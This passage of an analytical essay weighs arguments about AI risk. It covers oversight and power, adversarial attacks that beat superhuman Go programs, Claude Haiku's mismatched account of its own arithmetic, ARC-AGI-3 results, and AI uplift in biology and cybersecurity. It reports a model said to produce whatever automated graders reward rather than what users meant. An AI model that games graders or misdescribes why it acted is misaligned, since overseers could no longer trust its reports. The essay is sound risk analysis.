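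Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. When Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, a hospital or a finance ministry had no obvious reason to change what it did the next day. But a danger can grow without passing a milestone. A driver who has had ten drinks is far more dangerous than one who has had two, even though no particular drink turns a safe driver into a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue well against a single critical point, but less well against the idea that risk rises with capability. If people can recognise AGI only afterwards, they also have to prepare for it before they know it has arrived.

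### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is a property of the system itself, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people let the system do. They find both in the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They class proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels as capabilities, and ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to humans as forms of power. People can choose, they argue, not to let AI operate without oversight, however capable it becomes.

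For many systems, the distinction between capability and power is clear. DeepMind could make AlphaFold far more accurate without giving it any power, while a crude program that controls missile launchers has a great deal. The distinction is less clear for hacking and persuasion, where capability partly determines power because a system can use these abilities to gain power that nobody meant to grant. For example, a system that is good enough at breaking into computers can reach machines its owner never connected it to.

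The main disagreement is over how long people could keep withholding power from AI systems. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. The forecasters expect these limits to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so they consider it essential to make the system's own goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in controls outside the system.

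### Why a narrow threshold has the same problem

If effects depend on deployment, neither general intelligence nor superhuman skill in one dangerous field settles how risky a system is. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws, have been superhuman at this task for years, and anyone can download them. Yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

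The fuzzer example refutes the claim that superhuman skill at finding flaws must lead to disaster. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because a fuzzer can't plan a break-in, write the code for it or adapt when a defender responds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may again upset the balance between attack and defence, as the first computer worms did, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

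Their view also implies that narrowness does not by itself limit the harm a system can do, because how far the harm spreads depends on what people have connected the system to. A narrow system might control nuclear weapons, for example. Other sceptics find narrowness more reassuring. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) treats the failures of narrow systems as limited in scope, even when they are dire, because each system works in a particular domain.

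### Physical limits and human checkpoints

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the same nuclear example in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They think that in an autonomous strike system, a flawed AI of limited intelligence is more likely than a superintelligence to cause mass deaths by accident. But they mainly argue against the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity on its own initiative.

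They begin with extinctions that one species has caused by competing with another for the same resources, hunting it, or changing its environment so much that it could not survive. AI does none of these things by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, and it could do without people only if machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories, shipping and other logistics. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software. Each step towards full automation would take years and give people a chance to intervene, as would any decision to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction. They argue that until automation is complete, a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

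This is a strong argument against sudden extinction by an AI that wants to survive. It is much weaker against Sotala's lower standard of ten million deaths, since an AI could kill that many people and leave its supply chain largely intact. It also assumes that the AI would understand its own interests and act on them, which a malfunctioning system might not do. Finally, a checkpoint only helps if people are willing to stop there, and someone building one more automated factory or data centre would probably think of it as an ordinary investment rather than the last chance to keep control.

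Richards and colleagues also point out that intelligence has not determined which species survive. In the Late Devonian period, newly diverse plants probably helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and many of the animals that died out were more intelligent than plants. The example counts against Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, but it is poor support for complacency because it means that something with no intelligence can destroy most species.

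### Attackers do not have to wait

The slow pace at which institutions adopt AI does not protect against someone who wants to do harm with it. An employer may need years to reorganise an office around AI, but a criminal with a laptop needs no training budget or change in the law. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but not of the risks. Replying to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they agreed that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. They said their case on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society can withstand an attack.

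They call that second quality resilience. For computer security, it means paying people to report flaws and using AI to test hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical know-how as well as information. They prefer these measures to broad restrictions on AI models because they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might help briefly, but if they failed, a policy that relied on them would fail everywhere at once.

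The weak point of this answer is timing, because hospitals and small government agencies are among the slowest institutions to change. The delays that protect jobs therefore also delay the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call governments' work on resilience so far underwhelming and blame, among other things, the many points at which American officials can block a decision. Their case on misuse depends on work that governments have mostly not done, while the models available to attackers improve every few months.

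The same asymmetry applies to another of their examples. Narayanan notes that even a superintelligence could not cure cancer quickly, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, but someone could release a pathogen without running a trial first.

### Whether people are free to say no

If people grant AI its power, its safety depends on whether they can realistically refuse to. A company that checks everything its AI does may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They argue that if a person had to approve every action, the approvals would in most cases be given without real review, or a less safe competitor would win. They favour other forms of oversight and expect businesses to want them because deploying an unreliable system is expensive, with self-driving cars as one example. They think regulation can strengthen this incentive where it is too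 weak.

This is plausible where failures are visible and the company responsible has to pay for them. It is less convincing where the harm falls on other people or shows up years later. Countries may also pressure each other. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the United States and China have competed more over building capable models than over deploying them, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their first essay. But *AGI is not a milestone* leaves out military AI, where a commander might fear losing to an enemy whose weapons fire without human approval.

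Pressure to hand control to AI could also grow as AI improves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that once a superintelligence existed, very strong forces would push people towards a handover, and every known alternative might look worse. Narayanan replies that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI had good goals, and he wants people to prevent it through policy instead of treating it as inevitable. He may well be right about what people should do, but that is poor evidence of how they will act under competition.

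### How quickly capability becomes useful work

Both sides can cite adoption figures. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He told O'Reilly that, according to OpenAI, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using its reasoning models on a given day in 2025. So AI reached many people quickly, but most of them used it lightly. The light use matters for jobs, while the number of people with access matters more for misuse. The feedback loop in AI research needs only a few companies to adopt AI heavily, and they already have.

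Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that high test scores mean a system can do real work. The Remote Labor Index is a good check on this because it uses freelance projects instead of exam questions. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

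The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a better model with better supporting software. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The number of successes on the 240 projects therefore rose from 6 to about 99 in just over a year.

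This is strong evidence that the gap between test scores and useful work can close quickly. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers would have to make AI useful largely one field at a time, since a single general-purpose model made these gains across varied projects. Still, the model fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who can't predict which ones must check them all. Narayanan's team found a similar problem when it measured agents' reliability, which covers how consistently they perform, how well they cope with small changes, whether they can tell when they have failed and how much damage their failures do. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

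The index tests agents on assignments that they complete without controlling a company's money, staff or machinery, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI had gained power. But a business that could get almost half of such work from an agent has a reason to give it passwords, a budget and less supervision. As scores rise, withholding power from agents costs businesses more, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of safety depends on people being willing to withhold it.

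### What Narayanan and Kapoor think now

Their conclusion has not changed much, but in 2026 they stated its conditions more clearly. In his July talk, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it. He also agreed that in one sense AGI is already here, because current models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. He still does not see AGI as a milestone, because self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate developments and none of them guarantees another.

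He doubts that self-improvement would produce humanlike AI because machines learn best where they can check the answers. They may make themselves faster and more efficient that way, but nobody has a clear test for creativity. The *AI 2027* forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years self-improvement will produce models capable enough to make all such claims about limits irrelevant. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed fits either forecast.

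In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. The essay defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They add that strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, and that no company could create it in a laboratory alone. Their concession is still a large one, because it means a sufficiently capable system, once deployed, would not be a normal technology.

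One forecast in the essay has already gone wrong. In November 2025, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but an AI system proved the Navier–Stokes result in 2026. Narayanan can explain this within his account because machines can check proofs. Still, capability is advancing faster than either side predicted, and the institutions meant to contain it have had less time to adapt.

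## Whether an AI must reason like a human to match human results

Sceptics about AI risk often point to something that people have and machines lack, such as intuition, common sense or a grasp of what words mean. The lack is reassuring only if a catastrophe would require that ability and a machine couldn't get the same result without it. AI may have no emotions, for example, but programs have beaten professional players at the strategy game StarCraft without them, and it isn't obvious that winning a struggle for power requires them either.

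### Getting there by another route

People usually combine several skills to do a difficult task. A machine that is much worse than people at one of these skills may still manage the whole task if it is good enough at the others, or has an advantage people lack, such as speed. This substitution argument implies that the first AI to match people at a task will probably have uneven skills, because its abilities improve at different rates. Anyone who waits for AI to become "human-level" at everything may therefore notice a dangerous ability too late.

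In chess, fast calculation can make up for weaker judgement. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov almost certainly had the better judgement. He could look at a board and see which few moves deserved thought. Deep Blue compensated by examining about 200 million positions a second. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking six moves ahead, three by each player, means about 1.8 billion lines of play (35⁶). A program can skip lines that could not change its choice, which in the best case lets it look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

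Suppose giving up a queen in chess forces checkmate five moves later. A grandmaster may sense the attack is promising and play the sacrifice. A program that judges positions only by counting pieces rates the sacrifice as a bad move at first, but if it searches far enough ahead, it finds the checkmate and plays the same move.

In their 2017 match, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while Stockfish examined tens of millions. AlphaZero still won because its neural network evaluated each position more accurately. The two programs reached superhuman chess by different methods, and neither chooses moves the way a grandmaster does.

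Search works so well in chess because the rules are exact, trying a sequence of moves takes almost no time, and nobody can dispute who has won. Few other tasks have all these features. A general can't fight the same battle 200 million times to find the best plan, and a simulation would mislead him if it modeled the enemy incorrectly.

AI agents have so far shown poor judgement about which research ideas to pursue, but an agent could do without good judgement if it could afford to test every idea. Suppose one of 100 plausible ideas works. If each test costs $1,000, an agent with no judgement will find it for at most $100,000. If each test is a $10 million training run, the search could cost $1 billion, and a researcher who can guess well would be very valuable. An AI's lack of a skill is therefore reassuring only if causing harm requires that skill and there is no affordable substitute.

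### The hole in superhuman Go programs

The best evidence against relying on substitution comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

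The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

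People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

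KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two more ambitious ones:

- Practice from trap positions stopped the original attacker completely. After further training, the attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the old trick.
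- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender made KataGo much better against every attacker it had already met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games at one superhuman setting.
- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one, a vision transformer, did not remove the weakness either.

The repairs made attacks harder to find, and attackers generally won less often when a defended program searched more. But the programs kept failing when the shape of the ring changed slightly, even though amateurs easily learn that a ring of stones can be captured. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots.

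This clearly shows that KataGo does not play Go the way people do, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system would be safe if its specialty were dangerous. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years after its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited the flaw in that time. The researchers found it because they could run KataGo's network on any position and play against it repeatedly. A company can do that with its own model, but the target of an attack usually can't, and may not get a second chance.

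KataGo was also at a disadvantage because its network stays the same between games, so a trick that worked in one game still works in the next. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would be on guard in the next game, and an AI that kept learning might be too.

The gap makes KataGo unreliable. That would matter a lot to an AI trying to stay in power for years against people looking for its weaknesses, but less to a criminal who needed the system to work once. Where people rely on an AI to protect them, a hidden gap is dangerous because an attacker can create the situation in which the AI fails. Wang and colleagues say a similar failure could be dire in automated trading or self-driving cars.

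### How a language model adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as it produced its answers, including its answer to 36 + 59.

A schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds the tens. In the model, one path through the network instead estimated the total, while another worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

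Haiku wasn't necessarily lying when it misdescribed how it did the sum. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. People's accounts of their own thinking are often wrong too. *Language model mysteries revealed* notes that the technique used to study Haiku captures only part of what happens inside a model. The result is also limited to a sum that Haiku did without writing out any steps. A model that writes out a long calculation may depend on those steps.

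This finding concerns the process, which is one of the three things that "reason like a human" can mean. The model's answer is right, and the range of sums it can do is a separate matter. The finding is also a reason not to take a human-sounding explanation as a sign of human-like reasoning, as people often do. This matters for supervision because an AI agent's explanation of why it moved some money or deleted a file may be plausible but have little to do with what caused the action.

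### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that models trained to reason step by step were less capable than they seemed. They tested such models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255 and 15 take 32,767.

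The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on moderately difficult puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. This was the most striking result, because following a known procedure should be easier than finding one.

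Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, partly as a joke, but some of its objections were serious. The Apple team had asked models to write out every move, and the largest puzzles needed more text than a model could produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, several models wrote one.

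Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when given only puzzles that had a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, which fit comfortably within a model's length limits, so Lawsen's point about length does not explain this failure.

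Both sides were therefore partly right. The models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text, which is a real weakness in their process. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without disks or paper, though they would probably do better once told the rule. But writing a program is another case of substitution. An agent that can run its own code doesn't have to work through each move in text, so the weakness has little effect on its results. It would still matter in a task that no program could take over, such as keeping track of a long negotiation.

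### Learning a game without instructions

Tools are less help when the system doesn't know what the problem is. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games that test this. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The foundation says people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level.

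To score a system on each level, the foundation divides the number of actions people need by the number the system takes, then squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people typically do. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By comparison, a system that finished only the easy first level of a five-level game, using five times as many actions as people, would score about 0.3%.

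The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports why models were failing in the spring. The foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The models noticed what individual actions did but failed to combine these observations into an understanding of how the game worked. They also mistook new games for familiar ones.

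The gap did not last. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted set-up, at its highest effort setting, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human solver on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. By November, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

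#### What the two set-ups measure

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one, even with effort set to "none". Extra reasoning made so little difference in the adapted set-up that the model had apparently mainly lacked memory in the standard one.

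A human player remembers why she made her last move without writing it down, so the adapted set-up seems closer to human conditions. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same equipment. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should not need the adaptation. For assessing risk, the adapted score is more relevant, just as it makes sense to test a system together with its tools.

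#### Whether the model plays as people do

Older research suggested that people and AI solve ARC puzzles differently. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study in which 316 people tried the 400 public evaluation puzzles from the first version of the test. People and AI systems generally struggled with different puzzles. The survey concludes that AI relied on surface features where people used abstract reasoning. The mismatch is good evidence that their methods differed, but it doesn't show that the AI's method was shallow.

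GPT-6 Astra's notes are some evidence that it didn't reason like a human. It described each game in a compact code it had invented, listing the positions of objects, the rules for how they interact, and the next actions in order. Hardly any human player would keep such notes. The addition experiment is a reason to be wary of what a model writes about its own thinking, but the model in that experiment explained its method after it had the answer. In the standard set-up, Astra's notes are all it carries from one move to the next, so it must rely on them to some extent when choosing its moves.

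The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he felt vindicated by the notes, but wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside the company knew much about how the system worked. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

High scores may also come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models had trained, by accident or design, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the test's two earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 once used the test's own number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation kept most of the new games secret and made them unlike the public examples. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, but models may still have practised on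 games of the same general kind.

A system built especially for the test can also score highly without anything like the range of a human mind. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, about what GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard set-up. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the competition uses a different set of secret games.

The dates may matter more to the argument about risk than the final scores. In March, anyone could have truthfully said that AI was hopeless at working out unfamiliar situations and therefore could not pursue goals in a world it had not been trained for. Within six months, AI was no longer hopeless at working out unfamiliar situations, at least in small games with fixed rules. A safety case that depends on AI lacking an ability has to be checked again with every new model.

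### What a new proof is evidence of

Mathematical proofs are the hardest results to dismiss. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

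Nobody had a proof for the model to copy, which shows that language models can do more than repeat what is in their training data. The proof is valid whether or not Claude understood it as a mathematician would. Whether real understanding requires experience is a separate question, which Lean can't settle. The proof is about as strong as evidence about results gets, though a person and a model produced it together.

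Lean's acceptance of a proof shows that the proof is correct, but reveals much less about how it was found. Lean would accept the same proof from a person with a brilliant insight and from a machine that had tried and discarded a million dead ends. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team described 2026 as a year in which frontier AI showed it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. If so, mathematics is more like chess than most people expected, with exact rules, attempts that take few resources and a definite test of success. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about how AI will perform on tasks that lack such a test.

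Proving a difficult theorem also does not show that a system has broad abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. In July the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up, according to The Decoder. OpenAI blamed the set-up. When the model's reasoning was preserved between moves, it finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had officially passed the first. Even so, a person who could solve a famous conjecture would not normally need special arrangements to make progress in a simple game.

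GPT-6.2 Astra has closed that gap, but Mowshowitz complains of another in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an automated grader will reward, which may not be what the user meant. This is one blogger's judgement, though he says that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, the model lacks a skill that most human assistants have, and this makes it more dangerous, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions does more damage the more capable it is.

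## What specialised and general systems have done in biology, computer security and markets

Most of the evidence so far has come from games, benchmarks and mathematics. Biology, computer security and financial markets are better tests of the rival views, because AI systems there have designed working viruses, found flaws in widely used software and moved share prices. If narrow systems did the most alarming things, a single superhuman ability looks more dangerous than defenders of the generality view allow. If general-purpose systems did them, their breadth may have contributed, or it may only have accompanied the ability that mattered. It also matters who supplied the goal, because a system that only carries out someone's plan is mainly a risk of misuse or accident, while one that finds its own way around people's restrictions is closer to loss of control.

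### Biology

#### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery program

A conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might work as medicines and normally marks down any that look toxic. To prepare for the talk, the researchers had it favour toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

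MegaSyn is among the narrowest AI systems, as it maximises a score that people chose. A narrow system's harmless purpose does not make it safe, because a program can use the same information to avoid poisons or to find them.

The exercise did not show that the program brought anyone closer to a weapon. Nobody made any of the molecules, and the software only predicted their toxicity. Urbina's team was uneasy enough to stop before shortening the list. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University points out that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. MegaSyn would help with one stage of the five-stage project described earlier, and that stage may not be a hard one, since governments have known of lethal nerve agents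 for decades.

#### Working viruses from genome models

Three years later, a specialised system's designs did work in the laboratory. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, used two models called Evo, which had learned from the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. A genome model works much like a language model, but it predicts DNA instead of text. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes the first complete phage genomes designed in this way.

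The team used ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes that does not infect people, as their template. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team built and tested 285 of them, and 16, or about one in 18, produced working phages, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025).

Each successful phage had between 67 and 392 mutations that its nearest natural relative lacks. One used a protein from a distantly related phage, a combination that human designers had tried and failed to make work. Mixtures of the new phages also overcame three bacterial strains that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, which ΦX174 alone could not do.

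People did nearly everything else. They chose the template and a harmless bacterium, prepared the models for this family of phages, wrote software to check the results, and discarded all but 285 of the candidates. Brian Hie, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that his team "didn't add anything" to the genomes, which is true only of the sequences themselves. The 6% success rate partly reflects the researchers' judgement about which designs to test, and an unfiltered sample would presumably have done worse.

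The phages support one premise of the argument about a single ability, that a system that can't hold a conversation or plan a day's work can design a functioning virus. They are weaker evidence that such a system is dangerous. The new phages grew in two related laboratory strains of *E. coli* but in none of the six other strains tested, and the developers had kept human viruses out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called that exclusion commendable, but warned that others could partly get around it and that nobody knows how easily.

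Longer genomes would also need much more laboratory work. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, says the main obstacle to a phage medicine is now making and testing designs, because as genomes get longer, the number of designs to build rises far faster than the cost of computing.

#### What biological models add to the risk

Evo is one of many such models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 advanced tools that the analysts examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so their developers cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

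Experts disagree about how much biological AI tools help an attacker. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3, a protein model that the EU's AI Act does not seem to regulate meaningfully, could make four of the steps easier, though they call these judgements subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the risk in practice.

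Part of this dispute is about how small improvements at several steps combine. If a tool made success at each of four steps 1.5 times as likely, the whole attempt would be about five times as likely to succeed (1.5⁴). But if one step were still nearly impossible, the attempt would remain very unlikely to succeed. Neither side has good measurements of the chance of success at each step.

The user of a protein model must also know what to ask for and what to do with the sequence it returns. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a language model could provide much of the knowledge a user lacks, though not a laboratory. If so, a general-purpose system's broad knowledge would make a narrow system more dangerous.

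#### General models as laboratory advisers

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a system can give practical help of this kind. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in 2025. Its 322 questions cover problems that arise in virology laboratories, many of which researchers learn to solve from experience rather than from textbooks. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

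A high score does not show that the model's advice would help a beginner. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. The participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who could use several language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

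The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

The results at a laboratory bench were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices. The researchers offered each novice 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with language models and the internet, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet.

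So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. A pooled estimate put the success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times as high with AI, though the range again included no benefit. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

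The gap between these two studies is the best evidence on what people still have to supply. On-screen information did not give novices steady hands, clean technique or the ability to notice that something had gone wrong. The trial also provided a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But both studies used models from 2025, and developers have been unwilling to rely on the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

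General and specialised systems are also starting to work together. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents can already run biological software and analyse data by themselves, and will probably use protein-design tools as they improve. Someone would still have to choose the goal, as people did in all of these biology studies.

### Computer security

#### Claude Mythos Preview

The leap in computer security came from a general-purpose model, unlike the most striking designs in biology, which came from specialised ones. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times,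 whereas Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is good evidence that dangerous abilities tend to arrive with useful ones. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the skill to coding and reasoning in particular, so a model trained only for software might have become nearly as good at it.

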